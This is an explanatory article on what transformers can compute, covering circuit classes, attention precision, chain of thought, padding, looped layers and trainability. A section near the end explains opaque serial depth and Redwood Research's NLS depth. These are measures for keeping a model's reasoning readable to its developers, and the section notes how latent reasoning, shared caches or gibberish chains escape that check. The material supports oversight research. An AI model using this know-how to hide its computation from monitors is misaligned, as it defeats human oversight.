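- An internal Claude model produced a proof of Valiant's conjecture that passed an automated check in the proof checker Lean, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. The conjecture is about circuits that add and multiply numbers, with no restriction to constant depth.
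- In an OpenAI model's paper on matrix multiplication, the researchers Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed an argument that finding a duplicate in a list of *n* items takes at least n·(log n)^a gates for some positive *a*, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. Lean has not fully checked this bound, but it couldn't settle the matter anyway. A circuit can find duplicates at constant depth by comparing all pairs, so the problem is already in AC0 and no bound on it could separate TC0 from NC1.

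If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, this argument that a transformer of fixed width can't track five objects would fail, but the equality alone wouldn't prove that such a transformer can track them. The argument also concerns lists of unlimited length, and *Learning to Read Events* cautions that the argument doesn't establish why a model makes errors on finite tests.

### How precision and attention change the class

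The class depends on the kind of attention and the number of bits. Besides soft attention and hard attention to a single position, theorists study averaging hard attention, which divides the weight equally among all positions that tie for the highest score.

| Attention | Precision | Every solvable problem is in |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, one position | any rational numbers | AC0 |
| Soft or averaging hard | fixed, rounding after every operation | AC0 |
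| Soft | fixed, rounding only after each complete sum | a counting logic strictly inside TC0 |
| Soft or averaging hard | proportional to log *n* | TC0 |
| Soft | polynomial in *n* | TC0 |
| Averaging hard | exact rational numbers | TC0 |

Hard attention to a single position therefore can't compute MAJORITY at any fixed depth, though one soft-attention head can. Because the simplification removes this ability, proofs about hard attention don't automatically carry over to real models.

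What a transformer with a fixed number of bits can't compute depends on when it rounds. Kolaitis and Sengupta put such transformers in AC0. But *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) gives an upper bound in terms of a logic that can count, which AC0 circuits can't do. The results are compatible because they model addition differently. If the network rounds after every addition, a long sum stops growing. With eight significant bits, for example, a running count of ones stops at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. If the network adds exactly and rounds once at the end, the sum can still carry information about a large count.

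The counting logic is weaker than TC0 in another way. It can check that a string has as many zeros as ones, but it can use positions only through their remainders, such as whether they are odd or even. It therefore can't define the set of strings made of *n* zeros followed by *n* ones, which is in TC0. This particular bound assumes a periodic positional encoding.

Logarithmic precision is probably the best match for real models. They use 16 or 32 bits per number regardless of the input length n, but log₂ n is only about 20 even for a million tokens. With a fixed number of bits, an attention weight of 1/n would eventually round to zero as n grows, and a head could no longer average over the whole context.

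TC0 is an upper bound, and transformers may not be able to solve every problem in it. Kolaitis and Sengupta call the bound essentially tight, but only if the width may grow polynomially with *n*. Altabaa and colleagues report a conjecture that constant-width transformers cannot solve some TC0 problems. This is plausible, since a transformer of constant depth and width does on the order of *n*² operations, while a TC0 circuit may have *n*¹⁰ gates or more.

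### Limits that need no conjecture

Other limits follow from how little information passes between parts of the context. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, considered a prompt that lists the mothers of *n* people and the professions of *n* people, then asks for the profession of John's mother. Answering means composing two functions, *g* (mother of) and *f* (profession of). They proved that a single attention layer with *H* heads, *d* numbers per head and *p* bits per number can't always answer correctly if

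H(d + 1)p < n·log₂ n

In the proof, three imaginary people each hold part of the prompt. Faye has the list of professions, Grace has the list of mothers, and Xavier has the question. Each head's output at the question is a weighted sum of value vectors divided by the sum of the weights, and both sums split into a part from each person's tokens. For each head, Faye can therefore give Xavier everything the layer needs from her list by sending *d* numbers for the first sum and one for the second. With H heads and p bits per number, that is H(d + 1)p bits.

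Even if Grace tells Xavier who John's mother is, Faye doesn't know which entry he needs, so her message has to describe her whole list. There are nⁿ possible lists, and telling them apart takes n·log₂ n bits. If her message is shorter, some pairs of lists produce the same bits, and Xavier will get the answer wrong for one list in such a pair when the question concerns an entry where they differ.

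Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer with 128 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, Faye may send 32 × 129 × 16 = 66,048 bits, so the theorem applies once *n* reaches about 5,340. A prompt of that size has nearly 10,700 facts, perhaps 64,000 tokens. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 128 heads per layer, which raises the threshold to about 18,600. Above the threshold, Peng and colleagues also give a minimum error rate over random lists and questions. For a layer of the 8B model, it is about 17 percent at *n* = 10,000.

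Peng and colleagues suggest that this weakness may cause hallucinations, and they suspect that it also affects models with many layers, but the theorem doesn't support that suspicion. Once each fact is in a single vector, one layer can bring the mother's name to the question and the next can look up her profession, much as an induction head does. The 8B model has 32 layers, so its mistakes on questions like this need another explanation.

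Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky had used similar reasoning in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (2023) to show that triples are harder for a transformer to match than pairs. In pair matching, the task is to find a partner for each number in a list such that the two add up to a multiple of *M*. A single head can do this by turning every number *x* into the angle 2πx/M. For two numbers with angles *a* and *b*, the dot product of the query (cos a, sin a) and the key (cos b, −sin b) is cos(a + b), which is largest when the numbers add up to a multiple of *M*. Scaling up the scores then concentrates the attention on the partner. Peng and colleagues note that feed-forward networks of comparable size can't match pairs.

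In triple matching, three numbers have to add up to a multiple of *M*, but an attention score compares only two tokens. To see why one layer isn't enough, suppose Alice and Bob each hold a set of indices between 2 and *n* + 1 and want to know whether the sets overlap. They write a list together. Alice puts in *i* for each index *i* in her set, Bob puts in *M* − 1 − *i* for each index *i* in his, and they fill the gaps with ones and add a final 1. If *M* is large enough, this final 1 belongs to a matching triple exactly when some *i* is in both sets, since 1 + *i* + (*M* − 1 − *i*) = *M*. Finding out whether the sets overlap requires *n* bits of communication, so a single layer needs *H*(*d* + 1)*p* to be at least *n*. A single layer of the 8B model's size therefore can't do triple matching on lists of more than about 132,000 numbers.

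### Several layers without a conjecture

Such proofs are much harder for deeper networks, because after the first layer each position holds a mixture of information from other positions. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, were the first to prove a limit for any constant number of layers without relying on a conjecture. Their task is to compose *L* functions. The prompt lists the function tables in reverse order of use, followed by the question. From the second function on, each step also needs a piece of the question as input, so no position near the beginning can work out the composition in advance.

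The proof depends on the causal mask, which prevents earlier positions from receiving information from later ones. At each layer, Chen and colleagues find a large set of possible function tables that would all send the same information to the later positions. After *L* layers, some tables that lead to different answers still give the last position the same information.

They prove that an L-layer transformer can't solve the task if

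Hdp ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

where *n* is the length of the prompt. With one more layer, a tiny network suffices, whose size grows only with a power of log *n*. An unmasked transformer needs on the order of log *L* layers, because its positions can combine neighboring functions in parallel. The task also becomes easy if the model may write down intermediate results.

However, the theorem places no limit on any practical model. For Llama-3.1-8B, Hdp is 32 × 128 × 16 = 2¹⁶. The inequality would hold only for prompts of at least 2²⁵⁶ tokens if the model had one layer, and at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tokens if it had two. The theorem does establish that no modest increase in width can replace depth when inputs are long enough.

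A comparable proof for transformers without the mask would be a major advance in complexity theory. Chen and colleagues show that proving even a lower bound of n^ε on the size of unmasked transformers, for some constant ε > 0, would imply circuit lower bounds that researchers have long failed to prove.

### What additional layers buy

Depth helps most when a network can combine partial results instead of following a chain one link at a time. In the k-hop example b d a b c a, the first hop goes from the last "a" (position 6) to the "b" in position 4, and the second goes from there to the "d" in position 2.

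All positions can find their first hop at the same time, using two layers as in an induction head. Position 6 then stores a pointer to position 4, and position 4 stores a pointer to position 2. In the third layer, position 6 attends to position 4 and copies its pointer, so it now points two hops back. Every other position does the same. Each further layer doubles the distance, to four hops, then eight, and so on. *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) uses this technique, called pointer doubling, to solve k-hop lookup with one head per layer, constant width and ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, which is 11 layers for a thousand hops.

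To find out whether fewer layers could suffice, Sanford and colleagues compare transformers with massively parallel computation (MPC), a model theorists developed for large data centers. In MPC, the input is spread over many machines, each with room for only a small part of it, say n^δ words with δ < 1. In each round, a machine may do any amount of computation on what it holds, then exchange messages that fit into its memory. They show that a transformer layer corresponds roughly to a constant number of MPC rounds, and vice versa. A well-known conjecture states that telling one large cycle from two cycles of half the length takes a number of MPC rounds proportional to log *n*. If this conjecture is true, k-hop lookup needs a number of layers proportional to log *k*, unless the width grows quickly with the input.

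MPC and TC0 measure different resources. MPC counts only communication between machines, not computation within them, so tracking five objects is easy in MPC. If there are a million moves and each machine has room for a thousand, a thousand machines can each combine a thousand moves into one permutation, and a single machine can combine the results in the next round. Altabaa and colleagues cite a theorem by Roughgarden, Vassilvitskii and Wang that extends this to every problem in NC1, with only a constant number of rounds. MPC is therefore a good guide to the difficulty of problems in which information has to travel far, such as k-hop lookup, but not to the difficulty of tracking five objects.

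In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that transformers whose depth grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length can determine whether a path connects two points in a graph. They also proved that these transformers can recognize every regular language, meaning every set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognize. Under standard conjectures, transformers of fixed depth can do neither in general.

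### Shortcuts through step-by-step problems

A finite-state machine reads one symbol per step and updates its state, which can take only finitely many values. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash, Goel and colleagues, 2022) proved that a transformer can simulate *T* steps of any such machine with a number of layers proportional to log *T*. In the five-object problem, for example, each position starts with one move. Layer 1 combines each move with the one before it. Layer 2 combines each result with the result two positions back, and later layers do the same at distances of four, eight and so on. After ten layers, each position has the combined effect of up to 1,024 moves. Five objects have only 120 permutations, so a feed-forward layer can combine any two of them with a table of 14,400 entries.

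This makes the limit on five objects much less severe than it sounds. If each doubling takes one layer, 32 layers are enough for four billion moves, far more than any current context holds. Even at four layers per doubling, 32 layers would cover 256 moves, so a model that loses track after twenty moves hasn't run into the TC0 barrier.

For many machines, the number of layers doesn't have to grow with *T*. Liu and colleagues prove that O(*s*² log *s*) layers are enough for a machine with *s* states if its moves contain no non-solvable group. They use a theorem by Krohn and Rhodes, by which any finite-state machine can be broken down into a chain of simple parts. If the machine contains no non-solvable group, each part either counts modulo some number or remembers the last value it was set to. Attention can count by averaging, and it can recover the last value by finding the most recent position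 that changed it.

Three objects placed on a circle are a good example. We can describe their arrangement by whether they are in their original order or its mirror image, and how far they have turned. Every move consists of a turn, possibly followed by one fixed reflection. A first group of layers counts the reflections before each move. If the count is even, the move's turn counts forwards, and if it is odd, the turn counts backwards. A second group adds up the signed turns and takes the remainder after division by three. This method needs the same number of layers for ten moves as for ten thousand, but it contains PARITY as a subproblem, which is easier to represent than to learn. *Learning to Read Events* notes that trained models do learn shortcuts that work at training lengths but fail at longer ones.

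Chiang almost completely settles which regular languages transformers with averaging hard attention can recognize. Barrington and colleagues had proved that every regular language is either NC1-complete or solvable by AC0 circuits with additional gates that count modulo a fixed number. With suitable positional encodings, constant-depth transformers can recognize every regular language that these circuits can solve. If TC0 ≠ NC1, they cannot recognize any of the NC1-complete ones.

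## How do written reasoning, filler tokens and repeated layers raise the limit?

The limits described so far apply when a transformer has to answer in a single forward pass. But a language model runs a new forward pass for every token it writes, so it can work through a problem in a *chain of thought*, intermediate text that it writes and reads before it answers. Within one pass, information moves up through the layers and from earlier positions to later ones, but never from a higher layer to a lower one. Writing a token gets around this because the last layer's output determines the token, which then enters the first layer at the next position and goes through all the layers.

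### Computing PARITY one bit at a time

For the input 1 0 1 1 0, a model can write the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, with 1 for odd and 0 for even:

1, 1, 0, 1, 1

Each written bit depends only on the previous written bit and the next input bit, and it is 1 if they differ. The last written bit is the answer. The rule stays the same for a million bits. A model with *L* layers that writes *n* tokens can run up to *nL* layers in series. Tracking five objects works the same way. The model writes the current order after each move, and a feed-forward layer combines it with the next move.

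Finding the next input bit is hard because attention stores a count as a fraction. The number 3 becomes 3/8 at position 8 and 3/11 at position 11, and these don't match. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) solves this with the layer-norm hash. To store a count *x* at position *i*, the network forms the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) and rescales it to length 1. The division by *i* cancels, so 3 becomes (3, 1, −3, −1)/√20 at every position. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the numbers are equal and smaller otherwise, so hard attention finds the match. For 3 and 4 the product is 0.997, but for 1,000 and 1,001 it is only about 5 × 10⁻¹³ below 1. Soft attention would need extremely large scores to distinguish them.

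With this trick, a transformer can recognize any regular language by writing *n* + 1 tokens. If TC0 ≠ NC1, there are regular languages that no transformer of fixed size can recognize in one pass.

### What more steps buy

Let CoT(t) be the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing *t* tokens, where *t* may depend on the input length *n*, and let TIME(t) be the set that a Turing machine can solve in about *t* steps. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that

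TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

up to logarithmic factors on the right. The left half works much like the programmable transformer of Qiu and colleagues, with one written token for each step of the machine. Attention adds up the recorded moves to find the machine's current place on the tape, then retrieves the last symbol written there. The right half holds because an ordinary computer can simulate the transformer. There are n + t forward passes, and each compares a new position with at most n + t others.

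If *t* is a polynomial in *n*, both sides are polynomial. Transformers that write polynomially many tokens can therefore solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. The construction uses averaging hard attention, precision proportional to log *n*, a mask that also hides each position from itself, and a slightly generalized layer normalization. It shows that suitable weights exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal caution that training may not find them.

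Very short chains of thought add almost nothing to what a transformer can compute. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) show this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* by counting the possible chains. Suppose a model reads 1,024 bits and may write log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits before it answers, so there are only 1,024 possible chains. A circuit can try all of them at once, check whether the model would have written each one, and take the answer from the chain that passes. This makes the circuit about a thousand times larger but hardly any deeper, so a transformer with a chain of logarithmic length is still in TC0. The argument doesn't extend to a thousand written bits, because the circuit would have to try 2^1000 chains.

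Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer can simulate any circuit with *T* gates by writing *T* tokens, each the output of one gate. For the circuit "x₂ AND NOT x₁" with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model writes 1 for the NOT gate and then 1 for the AND gate. The positional encoding lists each gate's type and the positions of its two inputs, so attention only has to fetch two bits. The construction needs a constant number of bits per stored number and a width proportional to log *n*. But the positional encoding contains a different circuit for every input length, which again lets a designer build in answers that no algorithm could compute. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction avoids this by using one transformer for all lengths.

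Li and colleagues trained small transformers to combine permutations of five objects. One group wrote out the partial results and could read them back. A control group had the same partial results as training targets but could not read them back, and most of its models stayed near 20 percent accuracy, which is chance. The benefit of writing out partial results therefore didn't come just from more detailed training data. Since a number of layers proportional to log *n* is enough for this task, some of the control group's failures probably came from training rather than from a limit on what the networks can represent.

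### A lower bound on the number of steps

If every attention head attends to a single position, a chain of thought for PARITY can't be much shorter than one token per input bit. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proved that the chain must grow at least in proportion to the input length.

Each head reads only one position at a time, but which position it reads can depend on the whole input. A single head can compute the AND of a million bits by looking for a 0, so it isn't obvious that PARITY needs a long chain. The proof fixes some of the input bits so that they attract the heads' attention. Every vector in the network then depends on at most *c* of the remaining bits, where *c* doesn't grow with the input. If the network has *L* layers with *H* heads each, fixing at most *cHL* more bits per written token makes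 the whole chain and the answer constant. When the chain is much shorter than the input, most bits are still free. Flipping any one of them should change the answer to PARITY, so the transformer must be wrong on some input.

The same argument gives linear lower bounds for finding the median of a list and for computing the middle bit of a product. Amiri and colleagues constructed a chain of about n·log n tokens, based on the Fourier transform, that computes the whole product of two *n*-bit numbers. The method taught in schools takes about n² tokens.

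The theorem doesn't cover soft attention. Chiang and Cholak constructed a two-layer soft-attention transformer that represents PARITY with no written steps. But trained soft-attention models seem to need long chains too. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits and let them write only every *k*th running parity. The models succeeded only for *k* up to about 3. It is an open problem whether another kind of attention allows much shorter chains that models can also learn.

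### Filler tokens

Filler tokens are tokens without relevant content, such as dots placed between the question and the answer. They give a model more positions to compute in, each with its own vector at every layer. But the dots don't depend on what the model has computed, so they can't carry results from the last layer back to the first. The longest path from the question to the answer still passes through *L* layers, and hardware can process all the dots at once. If the number of filler tokens is polynomial in *n*, the translation into circuits still gives constant depth and polynomial size. A transformer with filler tokens therefore stays in TC0, and if TC0 ≠ NC1, it can't track five objects through lists of every length.

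Extra positions can still help with problems that split into many independent parts. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tested this on 3SUM, a relative of triple matching. Given a list of short digit strings, the model must decide whether three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring tens. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 are both 10. An attention score compares only two tokens, but a filler position can first store the sum of a pair. The position for 75 and 22 stores 97, and in the next layer it searches the list for 13. The last position then only has to check whether any filler position found a match.

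Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on 10 million examples. For lists of 6 strings, it learned the task with or without filler tokens. For lists of 12, it reached 100 percent accuracy with filler tokens but only 66 percent without them, close to chance, even after five times as many passes through the data. To check that the model computed something useful at the filler tokens, Pfau and colleagues retrained only the last attention layer of a trained model, using fewer filler tokens. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of filler tokens and reached 98 percent with 60 percent of them.

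The models learned this only from training data that showed what each filler position should compute. Half of their training examples had a written chain of thought in place of the dots, with one step for each pair. Models trained only on examples with dots stayed at about 71 percent on lists of 14, no better than without filler. Pfau and colleagues also tried chains in which later steps depended on earlier results, as they do in most human reasoning. Models trained on a mixture of these chains and dots could not use the dots, with one partial exception among nine runs. Ordinary text contains little reasoning whose steps can be done in parallel, which may be why filler tokens didn't help Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, two older commercial models, on standard benchmarks.

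In these experiments, filler tokens probably made a solution easier to find for lists of 12 entries, rather than making one possible. The known lower bound doesn't rule out a transformer with 10 million parameters solving 3SUM in one pass for lists of up to 10,000 entries, though Pfau and colleagues consider that figure unrealistic, given what networks can learn.

### Exactly what padding adds

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that, with polynomially many filler tokens (which they call padding), transformers of fixed depth with averaging hard attention can solve exactly the problems in TC0. It had been unclear for some time whether filler tokens let transformers solve all of these problems.

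The proof uses an older theorem that every problem in TC0 can be written as a logical formula, with phrases such as "there is a position *i*" and "for most pairs of positions *i* and *j*". If the formula has *k* variables, the transformer gets n^k padding tokens, one for each way of assigning positions to the variables. For 3SUM, one padding token stands for "i = 2, j = 3, m = 4" and checks whether the strings at those three positions add up to zero. To evaluate "there is a position *m*", each token attends to all the tokens with the same *i* and *j* and averages their results. The average is 0 if every check fails and at least 1/n otherwise. "For most" works the same way, with a threshold of 1/2. Each layer evaluates one more level of the formula.

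This can take a lot of padding, such as a billion tokens for a formula with three variables and an input of a thousand tokens. Pfau and colleagues used only about n² padding tokens for 3SUM, because an attention head can itself search for the third string.

The result also depends on heads that can average. Amiri and colleagues proved that if each head uses hard attention to a single position, no polynomial number of dots is enough for PARITY, although *n* written bits are. In their experiments, which used ordinary soft attention, dots helped much less than running parities, even when there were far more dots than input bits.

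### Repeating layers

A model can also gain serial steps by running the same layers several times per token. This is called recurrent depth, and models that use it are called looped transformers. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the architecture of language models, gives Nanbeige4.2-3B as a simple example. Its 22 layers run twice, so each token passes through 44 layers, but the model stores weights for only 22. This saves memory, but the model still uses about as much computation as one with 44 different layers.

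Other designs vary the number of repetitions. Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model with 3.5 billion parameters that has two initial layers, a block of four layers that repeats, and two final layers. With 32 repetitions, it applies 132 layers in series. Going beyond about eight repetitions hardly helped on a test of everyday common sense but did help on math and programming. According to Raschka, another study from 2025 found that looping improves multi-step math but barely changes how many facts a model can memorize. This is to be expected, since looping adds computation but no storage.

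Repeating layers a fixed number of times gives a deeper transformer whose depth is still fixed, so it stays in TC0. The class grows only if the number of repetitions increases with the input length *n*. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that polynomial padding plus about log *n* repetitions gives exactly TC1, which has the same gates as TC0 but allows depth proportional to log *n*. TC1 contains NC1, which includes tracking five objects, and the problem of deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) extends the upper bound to soft attention and shows that with a constant number of bits per stored number, the limit drops to AC1, the corresponding class without majority gates.

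| Addition, for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| Nothing | at most TC0 |
| About log *n* written tokens | at most TC0 |
| Polynomially many filler tokens | exactly TC0 |
| Polynomially many filler tokens, and layers repeated about log *n* times | exactly TC1 |
| About *n* written tokens | every regular language, and some other problems |
| Polynomially many written tokens | exactly P |

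As the number of repetitions grows from (log *n*)² to (log *n*)³ and so on, padded transformers can solve more of the problems that parallel computers solve quickly. Most complexity theorists believe that P contains problems that padded transformers can't solve with any of these numbers of repetitions. If so, written reasoning can solve more problems than padding and moderate looping together, but it is slower, because the model has to finish each token before it can start the next.

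### How a shared cache can carry results back down

When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. A looped transformer normally has a separate cache for each pass through its layers. In each pass, a new token attends only to what earlier tokens stored in the same pass, so a path through the network can move to later passes but never back to earlier ones. If each token gets ten passes, a path that doesn't go through the written tokens contains at most ten passes, however long the text is.

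Geiping and colleagues describe a way to save memory that also allows more passes in series. Suppose each token gets ten passes but the cache has only five slots. Pass 6 then overwrites what pass 1 stored, pass 7 overwrites pass 2, and so on. In its first pass, the next token reads the keys and values from the previous token's sixth pass. It builds on them up to its own sixth pass, which the following token reads in its first. Each token adds five passes to the longest path, so a text of 1,000 tokens allows about 5,000 passes in series, even though no single token gets more than ten. The intermediate results travel through the cache, so the written tokens only provide positions and could be filler.

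Cache sharing doesn't have this effect if later passes reuse the keys and values from the first pass, because then no information flows back down. Sharing may also make a model worse. Raschka reports that the developers of Nanbeige4.2-3B halved its cache by sharing it between the two passes, but the model performed worse, so they released the version with separate caches.

We therefore learn little from a limit on the number of passes per token unless we also know how the cache works. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, which OpenAI has not confirmed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. As Raschka quotes him, Pachocki didn't specify whether he meant the depth for one token or for a whole text.

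### Measuring the depth between readable tokens

Developers read chains of thought to check what a model is doing. This check is more reliable if the model must write something down to carry out a long computation. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a measure of how much serial computation an architecture allows between two points that a human can read.

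The whole process of generating a text can be treated as one large circuit, in which each written token feeds into the forward passes after it. Some points in the circuit count as interpretable, normally the input and all written tokens. The *opaque serial depth* is the number of gates on the longest path between two interpretable points that passes through no others. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function such as ReLU to one number. Adding *m* numbers takes a depth of log₂ *m*, rounded up, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on.

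Take a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output:

| Part | Operations | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | multiply (1), ReLU (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | multiply (1), add four numbers (2), ReLU (1) | 4 |
| Output | multiply (1), add four numbers (2) | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

Strictly, the definition asks for the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. The limit on size rules out giant lookup tables, which would make every function look shallow. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit in general, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated such bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, where *T* is the number of tokens in the context:

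| Model | Upper bound | At the maximum context length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8·log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10·log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16·log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20·log₂ T | 11,662 |

Filler tokens add little serial depth, according to the formulas. Going from 1,024 to 131,072 tokens raises the bound for the 27B model by about 1 percent, from 11,522 to 11,662.

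These figures are upper bounds on what the architecture allows, and they don't measure reasoning. A Gemma model with random weights would get the same numbers. Each of the 11,662 steps is a single operation such as an addition, and a dot product of two vectors with 4,096 entries takes 13 steps in sequence. The bound also depends on how the circuit is arranged. An automatic calculator by Brown-Cohen and colleagues misses some shortcuts, so it gives 14,856 for the same model.

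The measure is more informative when used to compare architectures. Let *L* be the number of layers, *D* the width and *T* the number of tokens. The last column ignores the logarithms and assumes 60 layers and 1,000 tokens or reasoning steps.

| Architecture | Opaque serial depth grows at most like | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with written reasoning | L·(log T + log D) | 60 layers |
| Recurrent network | (L + T)·log D | 1,060 steps |
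| Transformer with continuous latent reasoning | L·T·(log T + log D) | 60,000 layers |

In a transformer that writes its reasoning, an opaque path can go up through the layers only once before it reaches a token. A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so a path can also run along the whole text. In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its final vector back into its first layer without turning it into a token, so each reasoning step adds a full stack of layers to the path. If a model can also store vectors in a permanent memory and work on them again later, *L*, *T* and *D* no longer limit the depth.

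The comparison depends on which points count as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that deciding this takes judgment. If researchers learned to read the vectors in latent reasoning, for example, its opaque depth would fall to that of an ordinary transformer.

### A version for practical use

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has turned the measure into rules that a company could apply before it trains a model. Under these rules, a written token counts as interpretable if three conditions hold. The model must have learned to produce such tokens by imitating text or other material that humans can understand. Its developers must not have added new outputs without a meaning humans can understand, such as invented symbols or mixtures of several tokens. They also must not have changed the model so that it treats its tokens as a code for other data, such as its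 own internal vectors. In addition, training must not adjust the weights by passing gradients back through the written tokens.

Redwood calls the result NLS depth, short for "Natural-Language-rooted node"-Separated depth. For a standard transformer, it is roughly

layers × (4·log₂ width + log₂ context length + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens has an NLS depth of about 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Running the whole stack four times per token would raise this to 20,640, and 1,000 steps of latent reasoning would raise it to more than five million. According to Redwood, no open-source model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. The rules also count opaque memories, so results that travel through a shared cache should add to the depth across the whole text.

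Some recurrent networks are much shallower than they look. Mamba, for example, normally carries a hidden state from token to token, but a parallel computation can produce the same outputs with only a logarithmic increase in depth. Since the definition uses the shallowest circuit, Redwood Research counts Mamba as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer. This fits the theorem that such models stay in TC0.

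NLS depth can also be misleadingly high. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a large value because it contains a long series of operations that each take very little compute, which Redwood considers a flaw in the definition. A low value doesn't guarantee readable reasoning. If further training turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish, its NLS depth stays the same, because the rules depend on how the developers built and trained the model, not on what it writes.

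## Why does training miss functions that a transformer can represent?

Chiang and Cholak chose weights by hand that make a two-layer transformer compute PARITY at every length, but none of the transformers they trained learned it. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) points out that recurrent networks fit PARITY easily and generalize to longer strings. It traces the transformer's difficulty to a property called sensitivity.

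### Sensitivity

The *sensitivity* of a function at a given string is the number of single-bit changes to that string that would change the output. Averaging this number over all strings of length *n* gives the function's average sensitivity. For three bits:

| Strings | Sensitivity of PARITY | Sensitivity of MAJORITY |
|---|---|---|
| 000 and 111 | 3 | 0 |
| the other six | 3 | 2 |
| Average over all eight | 3 | 1.5 |

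At 110, for example, MAJORITY changes if either 1 becomes a 0, but not if the 0 becomes a 1.

The gap widens with length. PARITY always has average sensitivity *n*, while MAJORITY's grows only as about 0.8·√n, because most long strings aren't close to a tie. At 1,001 bits, the values are 1,001 and about 25. A third function, FIRST, which outputs whether a string starts with a 1, has sensitivity 1 on every string of any length.

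### Why PARITY solutions are fragile

Attention averages over positions, so without layer normalization, changing one of *n* bits changes the output at any other position by at most a constant divided by *n*. But to compute PARITY, the output has to flip whenever a single bit changes. A network can produce this large change with very large weights or with layer normalization, which divides a vector by the spread of its entries and so magnifies small differences. Hahn and Rofin prove that the weights, this magnification, or both must grow with the input length if the function's average sensitivity grows faster than √(n log n), as it does for PARITY but not for MAJORITY.

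Strong magnification makes the network sensitive to small changes in its weights. Suppose an internal number is +0.001 for odd strings and −0.001 for even ones, and layer normalization turns these into +1 and −1. If a slight change in the weights adds 0.01 to this number, it becomes 0.011 or 0.009. Both are positive, so both become +1, and the network gives the same answer to every string.

Hahn and Rofin's main theorem makes this general. Take a transformer that answers +1 or −1 and is more than twelve times as wide as it is deep, and shift its weights by a small amount in a random direction. However small the shift, on long enough inputs

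average squared change in the output ≥ (average sensitivity)/n − a term that shrinks exponentially with the width

For PARITY, the first term on the right is 1. This is large, since the average squared change would also be 1 if the shifted network answered 0 to every string. For MAJORITY, the first term goes to zero and the theorem gives no lower bound. Hahn and Rofin also measured the effect in trained models and found that, as the training strings got longer, the loss became steeper around the PARITY solutions, while its steepness hardly changed around the MAJORITY ones.

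At any fixed length, the weights of a PARITY solution can change slightly without breaking it, but the change they can tolerate shrinks as the strings get longer. This is consistent with the partial success of Shaw and colleagues on strings of up to 20 bits. It also helps explain poor length generalization, since weights that work only on short strings are much easier to find than weights that also work on long ones. But the theorem describes only the weights near a solution, not the path training takes to reach them, so it doesn't prove that gradient descent can't find a solution.

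The fragility disappears if the model may write down running parities, because each written bit then depends on only two others.

### How much of the weight space computes a function?

In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (ICML 2026), Kövér, Butoi and colleagues ask which functions a transformer computes when its weights are drawn at random. They treat each setting of the weights as a point in a bounded region, so the settings that compute a given function take up some share of the region's volume. A setting counts as computing the function only if its output clears a fixed margin on every string, which rules out constructions whose confidence fades as strings get longer. They keep the token vectors and positional encodings fixed.

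Their results depend on the small constant ε that implementations of layer normalization add to the variance before dividing. If ε is greater than zero, each layer can magnify differences by only a limited factor. Changing one bit of the input then moves the output by at most a constant divided by the input's length, which is less than the margin on long enough strings. So no setting of the weights computes any non-constant function at every length. This rules out MAJORITY as well as PARITY. But the constant can be enormous. With ε = 10⁻⁵, a common choice, each layer may magnify differences by a factor of about 316, and six layers by about 10¹⁵, so the limit may not matter for strings of any practical length.

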